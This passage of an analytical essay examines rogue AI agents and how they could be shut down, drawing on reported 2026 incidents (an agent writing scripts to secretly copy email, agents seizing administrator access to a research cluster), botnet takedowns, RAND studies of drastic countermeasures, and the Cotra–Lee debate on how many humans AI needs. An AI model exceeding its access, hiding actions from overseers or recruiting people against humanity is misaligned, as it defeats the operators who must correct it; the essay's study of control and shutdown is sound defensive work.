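Outsiders often learn of such cases late. An incident in June involving Australia's Medicare portal became public only in September. The company Manifold Security counted 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, and that only 12% of the disclosures named the exact model and version. The true delays are probably longer, since the count leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed or admitted. Some disclosures are faster. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI reported on 18 November that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email, though it never ran them.

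In each of these cases, someone had launched the agents and could stop them. OpenAI could also lock away the model itself, which it did by encrypting the weights, moving them to restricted storage and removing the copies researchers had been using. Correction should be easiest under these conditions, yet it still took from days to months.

### Software that nobody owns

The longest record of software that kept running after its owners lost control of it comes from worms and botnets. Conficker, a Windows worm, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers, although Microsoft had published a fix the month before. By February 2009 Microsoft, several security firms and the organisations that manage internet addresses had formed a working group. The group cut off the channels Conficker's makers could use to send it instructions, and the makers eventually abandoned it.

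The infections lasted much longer. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found that nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years later. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference, and the worm was disappearing more slowly than Windows XP, the old operating system that many of the infected machines ran. The researchers suggest that some internet providers no longer thought a worm that nobody controlled was worth removing.

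If Conficker was on five million machines at its peak, its fall to one million in six years means that people removed about 0.07% of the infections a day. The illustration of copying against takedown used rates more than a hundred times higher, at 8% to 12%. Real takedown rates for a dangerous AI should be much closer to those than to Conficker's, because people would be trying harder. But Conficker shows how low the rate can be once the danger seems to have passed.

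A shutdown can also fail because people who know how to rebuild the system are still free. This happened with Emotet, a botnet that criminals rented to other criminals. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers that controlled it. In April they sent the infected computers an update that deleted nearly all copies of the malicious software, a far more complete clean-up than Conficker ever had. By November Emotet's remaining operators had rebuilt it with the help of another criminal network.

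An AI system would be harder to shut down than either in one way and easier in another. A computer infected with Conficker did very little without instructions from the worm's makers. An agent that carries its own model needs no instructions, so cutting off its communications would stop it from coordinating with other copies but would not make it harmless. But Conficker could go unnoticed on an old office computer for years because it used almost no computing power, while a capable model occupies expensive chips, and their owner will eventually want to know why they are busy.

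### Measures of last resort

If ordinary takedown failed, a government might consider drastic measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. His scenario was an AI system that had spread around the world, could run without human maintainers and threatened people on a vast scale. He found none of the three measures reliable.

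**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres, the main targets, may be better protected than most. Nobody could know how well the attack would work without trying it. People would certainly lose much of their electricity and communications just when they needed them, and other nuclear powers would have trouble telling the explosions from the start of a nuclear war.

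**Shutting down the internet** would aim to stop an AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers interfering with the system that routes traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the network. Interfering with routing would require control of most of the big backbone companies at once, and many of them are outside the United States. The directory would be easier to disrupt, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But networks keep their own copies of the directory, so the effect would take about a day to build up, and an AI might not need website names at all. Physical disconnection would slow traffic but not stop it. All three measures would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down the copies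 without the internet to organise the search.

**Specialised AI.** Vermeer sketches two kinds of program. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up the computing it needs. A "hunter/killer" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. He thinks these look more promising than the other options but remain highly speculative. His main worry about the hunter/killer is that it might need as much independence as the rogue AI to defeat it, and people might then lose control of the hunter/killer too. The hunter/killer would have the advantage that it could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find.

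Vermeer suggests using these measures in layers but does not dwell on how some of them would disable another. The hunter's advantage depends on data centres with power and a network. A pulse would destroy those data centres and an internet shutdown would isolate them, so a government that used either early would disable its best option. Vermeer does keep the pulse for last, after the other measures have failed.

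Vermeer's conclusions apply to an extreme case, and he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. He says such measures would probably be better than a pulse where authorities can identify specific targets. So his paper is weak evidence that people could not stop a few thousand copies of an agent on rented servers. It is better evidence that no single emergency switch exists, and that a government without agreements in place would have few good options. He concludes that countries need to coordinate beforehand, and that preventing such a crisis matters most.

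### Knowing who the attacker is

RAND, where Vermeer works, has also rehearsed the decisions. Its *Infinite Potential*, published in October 2025, describes four sessions in which participants played the US National Security Council's committee of senior officials during a worldwide cyberattack. At first they did not know who was behind it. In the second round, set a week later, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer systems. Participants then had to advise the president again.

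One of the main lessons was the need to identify who was behind the attack, because this affects how other countries respond. Threats or sanctions might work if a rival state launched the agents, but if nobody controls them, the rival may be a victim too, and its help would be essential. A wrong guess could set the two countries against each other while the agents keep copying themselves.

The exercise shows what officials would want to know, but not whether they would find out, because its organisers supplied the answer after a week. WorkOS also had its answer after a week, but only because the person responsible volunteered it, and its case involved one agent and one victim. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked out what had happened within days with the help of each other's records. Investigators would have much less evidence if nobody had launched the agent recently or if its owner kept quiet.

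### Few places to switch off

The best reason for optimism is that large numbers of capable AI systems cannot hide. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and the population of AI systems that worries Karnofsky could run only on facilities like theirs. His 300 million copies, at 10¹⁴ operations per second each, would need

$$\frac{3\times10^{8}\times10^{14}}{10^{15}} = 3\times10^{7}$$

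chips of roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each of these chips draws up to 700 watts, so together they would use about 21 gigawatts, eleven times what OpenAI's computing drew at the end of 2025. Utilities would know exactly where that power was going, and they could turn it off.

This is a strong argument against a takeover by sheer numbers, as long as the people who can shut the machines off are free to do so. It applies much less to small populations. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, as large as some that developers have already published, take up about 1,000 gigabytes when stored at one byte per parameter. They fit in the memory of a single server with eight 141-gigabyte chips. Ten thousand such copies would draw about 56 megawatts, enough to stand out in one building. Spread over a thousand hosts, they would use 80 chips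 at each and look like an ordinary customer to the host.

A large model's size also helps defenders because each copy costs more to run, which makes the model harder to spread even when nobody is looking for it. At the earlier price of $1.50 an hour per chip, a copy that needs eight chips costs $288 a day. The fraudster who took $10,000 a day could pay for 34 of these copies, compared with 277 copies of a model that fits on one chip.

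Concentration also gives a rogue agent something to capture. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing. OpenAI gives a narrower account, describing a research cluster and saying that its customers' data and its products were unaffected. The company regained control of the machines. Part of the environment ran on a cloud provider's machines, so the provider could have cut off that part even if the agents had locked OpenAI out entirely. An agent that takes over a computer through its software does not gain control of the building or the power supply, and the owner still has legal recourse.

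The July shutdown disrupted little, however. OpenAI halted everything connected with the research model on 25 July while it investigated, but only a few people used the model and no customer depended on it. None of the incidents of 2026 tested whether a company was willing to turn off a model that hospitals and banks relied on.

### What open weights change

If the agents in July had been running an open-weight model on rented servers, much of the response would have gone the same way. Hugging Face would still have detected them and removed them from its systems. Its investigators would still have found the address of a server, and they could have asked whoever rented it out to close the account. But no single company could have stopped every agent at the source and locked away the weights, as OpenAI did. Each host would have had to find and remove its own copies, and anyone could have started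 the agents again the next day.

OpenAI expects open models to be about as capable as its agents "soon". It competes with the companies that publish open models, so it has an interest in saying this, but the *International AI Safety Report* also estimates that open models lag by less than a year. If that estimate is right, by about the summer of 2027 people will be able to download a model as capable as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

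Open models help defenders as well. Hugging Face used its own open models to reconstruct what the intruder had done, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that safety depends on giving every defender broad access to AI. His company has a commercial interest in open models because its business is hosting them, but the July response supports his argument. A victim that must wait for permission to use a capable model will be slower than the agent attacking it. The case for publishing is strongest for models that help people detect and analyse intrusions but cannot carry out a long attack themselves. That distinction gets harder to make as the same skills serve both purposes.

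Once a model is public, people can still control the machines it runs on. Governments could require hosts to check who is renting large numbers of chips and to close an agent's accounts on notice, and they could agree in advance whom to call in other countries. The working group that contained Conficker took about three months to form after the worm appeared. In that time, 100 copies growing at 2% a day, as in the earlier example, would become about 600, which is still few enough to remove if somebody is counting them. The owners of a million old computers overlooked Conficker for six years. Few owners would overlook eight expensive chips for that long, but a host that is paid on time has no reason to investigate.

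## How many people it takes to keep AI running

Every shutdown in the last section took deliberate effort. Data centres would also stop if people neglected them, so an AI system that got rid of everyone today would not keep running for long. How long it lasted would depend on which work stopped and how much of it machines could take over.

### What would fail first

The times in this table are for a case in which everyone who works on one of AI's physical inputs stays home starting tomorrow. Without the map of AI production that Cotra has called for, they are only order-of-magnitude estimates, based on how the equipment works rather than on any trial.

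| Work that stops | What fails | How soon AI systems lose computing |
|---|---|---|
| Running power stations and the grid | Faults and fuel shortages that nobody corrects cause blackouts | Hours to weeks, plus a day or two on diesel generators |
| Looking after cooling | Pumps and fans break down, and servers switch themselves off when they overheat | Minutes after a complete breakdown, though spare equipment might put that off for months |
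| Repairing network links | Cut cables and broken switches isolate one site after another | Sites keep running but lose touch with each other over weeks or months |
| Replacing faulty chips | Servers fail one at a time | Years |
| Making chips | Factories stop within hours or days | Years, because existing chips keep working |

Power is the weakest point. Grid operators have to match supply to demand continuously, and most power stations need fuel deliveries or regular attention. When the grid fails, a data centre runs on batteries for minutes until its diesel generators start, and the generators typically have a day or two of fuel on site. A data centre with its own solar panels and large batteries might run for months before dust, blocked filters or a broken pump stopped it.

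Chip factories would also stop early, because they need a constant supply of power, pure gases and chemicals, but their loss would be the last to affect AI systems. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, as in the earlier example, half would still work after six and a half years, provided the power stayed on.

The number of people AI needs depends on how long it has to keep running. An AI system would need grid operators and repair crews to keep today's machines running for a year, but no miners and hardly any chip workers. To keep going for fifty years, it would need all of these workers or machines that could do their jobs.

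### Ten years or fifty

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee gave very different estimates of when AI could do all this work itself. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, and had written in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

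Lee's doubts come from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he knows of no major breakthrough they needed. He suspects engineering, maintenance and thin profits held them back. Once someone builds a humanoid prototype with all of a person's physical abilities, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies.

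Cotra expects software progress to speed up hardware progress. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outdo the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. Such systems could direct human workers to build robots, and perhaps within a year or two the robots could run the chip factories, repair them and gather the raw materials. She stressed that she was very unsure how hard this would be.

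She also asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a trend in which production of good robots doubled every year. He agreed that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it starts, but he didn't think today's humanoids were good enough to count as the start.

Shipments of humanoid robots have risen sharply. Robot makers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Sellers' *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026). Other counts vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a claim of more than 40,000 by the head of another Chinese body. Even the lowest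 count, 19,100, is nearly four times the same firm's figure for a year earlier. Morgan Stanley had already raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

How soon the world could have 100 million humanoid robots depends heavily on whether this growth lasts. IDC expects shipments to rise from about 18,500 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2030, doubling about every eleven months. If that pace continued and each robot lasted five years, there would be 100 million humanoids around 2037. But production of robotic arms, an older product, doubles only about every eight years. If humanoids slowed to that pace after 2030, they would not reach 100 million until about 2071. The first date is close to Cotra's forecast and the second to Lee's median, though these rough calculations don't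 show that the robots could do the necessary work.

The early growth rate is a poor guide to which is right. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, call it "probably anomalous", because production started from a tiny base and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. They calculate that the world's supply of precision gearboxes now limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Elon Musk has said that Tesla, which began building its Optimus robot on a production line this autumn, will need at least a year to reach 20,000 a week. That would be over a million a year, about twice what the world's gearbox supply could support today. But gearbox makers can expand. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

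### Hands, and the brains that control them

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are of little use mainly because they have bad "brains". If so, better AI would make the tens of thousands of existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A robot can dance more easily than it can pick up something fragile, which requires exactly the right force. Human hands have many touch sensors that help them apply the right force.

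Collier, who moderated the debate, said that, as she understood the roboticist Rodney Brooks, robots lack the sensors to collect the data they would need to learn human touch. She added that engineers might get round this by combining other sensors, much as self-driving cars supplement cameras with radar and laser sensors. Lee conceded that good hands might not be essential, because if cheap, reliable robots had clumsy hands, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

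The best robot hands now match or surpass a human hand's dexterity, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, but Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says they can't match its sensitivity. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch. In the autumn a division of the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot launched a hand with touch sensing over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. That description comes from the company, and covering a hand with sensors does not make it as sensitive as skin.

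Some evidence also supports Cotra's emphasis on brains. Astra, an OpenAI model that nobody designed to control machines, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. But skills that robots learn in simulation often fail in a real building, where a kerb or a child may be in the way.

Humanoid robots have been much less impressive in factories than in demonstrations. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoids in one Chinese car-parts workshop produced over 60,000 parts in a year. Each takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. If every part needs one load, a single skilled worker could have done the year's work in about 250 hours, or just over six weeks of full-time work. According to the article, humanoids are at least eight years from doing wiring, welding and painting in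 car factories.

In BMW's eleven-month trial in South Carolina, robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts but did no other job. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that humanoids slow down or stop when the part or its position changes. This limits self-sufficiency more than low speed does, because a slow robot can work all night, but one that stops at anything unfamiliar cannot replace a repair technician.

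### Repairs

Lee thinks durability is as big an obstacle as dexterity. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out is not worth buying, however clever it is.

The number of robots in use settles at roughly the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each robot lasted five years, 50 million would be in use. If each lasted a week and nobody could repair it, there would be fewer than 200,000. Making robots last longer can therefore increase the workforce as much as building more factories can.

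Small faults also require people. The car-parts robots succeed more than 98% of the time. At 98%, each one fails about once every 50 loads, or roughly every half hour. If a person took five minutes to fix each failure, one person could look after only six robots. At 99.9%, the same person could look after about 125. Robots may be able to correct some of these failures by trying again, so one person may be able to look after more.

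Brooks expects this improvement to be slow. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks says robots need ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before they work 99.9% of the time, and ten more for each additional nine of reliability. Lee draws the same lesson from Waymo's self-driving cars, which could handle 99% of cases ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

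Falling prices support Cotra's view. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* reports that IDC's average robot price fell from $37,000 to $29,600. There is much less evidence that robots have become easier to maintain. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, AgiBot said that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype. Reflex, an American robot maker, wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. Such wires would last about three years in a joint that bent every five seconds day and night, but this is a design target for one component.

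Robot makers have mostly reported how many robots they ship, not how much work the robots do. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a better measure that AgiBot proposed in October 2026. The measure multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work without human control and by their efficiency compared with a benchmark for the task. It would still leave out the hours people spend on repairs, the figure Lee most wants.

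### Know-how, and who would pay to automate it

Lee's other main reason for doubt is chip workers' unwritten knowledge. He suspects that this knowledge, more than their physical labour, makes Taiwanese factories hard to reproduce in America. He also questions how much a chipmaker would gain by replacing these workers. It would save thousands of salaries, but the factory might not run much faster, since machines probably do most of the routine work already.

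Cotra responds that demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC is expanding. Companies that want more factories cannot find enough trained people to run them, so automating the work would pay for itself by making new factories possible, even if existing ones ran no faster. Lee agrees that building more factories would be profitable and that people would push for this automation. They still disagree about how much of the know-how AI systems would pick up.

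Collier raised the harder problem that chip factories are only part of the supply chain. Someone also has to mine the ores and make thousands of minor parts, and automating each of those jobs separately may bring little profit. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do them, much as one language model learned to write code, essays and history answers at about the same time. If she is right, nobody would need a separate business case for automating a small quartz mine. Without such robots, AI could still need people for the jobs that are least profitable to automate, long after the chip factories had automated.

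Companies are now paying to record unwritten skills, which supports Cotra's view. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, pays people to wear sensors while they work and sometimes offers to cover an employee's entire salary. AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre site where people produce training data by remotely guiding robots through everyday tasks.

But robots have learned only simple skills so far. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) describes a humanoid for clothing factories that moves cloth at 20% to 30% of human efficiency, according to its maker. Experienced workers can tell what is wrong with a machine from its noise and vibration, and nobody has yet taught robots to do this. Even tightening a screw is difficult for robots, because some nuts are slightly out of shape and a mechanic adjusts the angle by feel.

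### Routes that do not need robots

Cotra's forecast also includes the possibility that AI systems skip humanoid robots and develop the small self-copying machines mentioned earlier. She thinks it is hard to argue that this is very unlikely.

Lee accepts that enough intelligent systems would probably find a way to keep themselves running without people, but he thinks this might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many respects, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Copying a body that heals itself might be just as hard.

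This disagreement is about how quickly superhuman systems could invent things, and the 2026 evidence about humanoids does not bear on that. Cotra's estimate of the chance of self-sufficiency within ten years would therefore not fall to zero even if robot production stopped growing tomorrow.

### Counting the people AI needs

Alongside her map, Cotra wants a running count of the people needed to keep AI going. This has an advantage over a date for full self-sufficiency because the count would show change long before it reached zero. Her starting figure of tens of millions is a guess, which Lee did not dispute.

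She thinks it matters greatly whether AI needs a million people, 100,000 or 1,000. If it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced workers could be enough. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would gladly work for an AI system that had turned against everyone else. Those 80,000 people worldwide would be less than 0.3% of a required workforce of 30 million. But they could fill a required workforce of 5,000 if one in sixteen had or could learn the right skills. They would need less skill if the AI gave them instructions through an earpiece.

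A small workforce could organise a strike more easily, but 5,000 people are also much easier to watch, reward or threaten than 30 million.

Lee doubts that the number will fall so far. Cotra asked him whether millions of robots might need only thousands of people for the awkward jobs that remained. He said no, because those jobs would be spread around the world and each would need someone on site. He wasn't sure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

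His argument is stronger than it first sounds, because each site needs a minimum number of people however little work is left for them. If 20,000 mines, power stations and factories each had a staff of 100, they would employ two million people. If robots took over 99% of the work, the remainder would be enough for one full-time person per site, or 20,000 in total. But faults happen at any hour, and covering one post around the clock takes about five people. If each site needed three different skills at all hours, it would need 15 people, or 300,000 across all sites, so automating 99% of the work would cut the workforce by only 85%.

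It would undermine this argument if robots could do the last 1% of the work, even badly, or if AI instructions let one person do the work of three specialists. With one generalist post per site, the total falls to 100,000. Crews that travel between sites could cut it further where sites are close together, but not at a remote mine. Workers also need food, medical care and much else, so counting the people who provide these would make the total several times larger.

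Making the robots might take surprisingly few people. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories producing 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, and that building the factories would take about 40,000 people. These figures leave out the mines and suppliers that the factories depend on, where Lee expects people to remain indispensable.

### Which signs have moved

Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign he was wrong. The number has risen rapidly, but most of the robots do not yet do ordinary work. IDC estimates that about 30% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went into real-world use, up from about 16% in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts manufacturing at 13%, warehouses at 5%, and entertainment, research and data collection together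 at over 60%.

A third firm, Smart Analytics Global, says that more than 70% went to industrial or commercial uses, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The firms' figures may differ partly because they define commercial use differently. A robot that a company rents out for shows, for example, earns money without replacing a worker. The lower figures fit better with an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, in Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China*. He estimates that only a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 did real work. He has little reason to understate the number, since his company supplies the industry.

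According to IDC, about 7,500 of the robots shipped in those six months went into real-world use, compared with about 3,000 in all of 2025. Deployment is growing fast but is still very far from the target. Gartner, another research firm, predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in production in factories or supply chains by 2028.

The sign Cotra most wants to see, automation across the whole AI production chain, is harder to judge. In modern chip factories, overhead carriers already move wafers between machines, and operators can run solar farms and many hydroelectric stations remotely. This automation long predates humanoid robots, and it fits Lee's picture of machines that do nearly everything while people repair them. The humanoid robots described above work in car-parts workshops, warehouses and clothing factories, not in chip factories or power stations. Cotra wrote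 in 2026 that removing all the people from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero.

Politics may also slow automation in the United States, which hosts much of the world's AI. In July 2026 the country banned foreign-made humanoid robots, DW reported. Chinese companies make about 95% of the world's supply, so American data centres and chip factories that wanted humanoids would have to wait for American makers, which so far ship only hundreds.

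Strikes, storms and epidemics sometimes keep most workers away from chip factories and power stations, and companies record what happens to output and how soon the first machine needs a person. Researchers could use these records to start the map that Cotra wants and to replace the rough times in the table above with measured ones.
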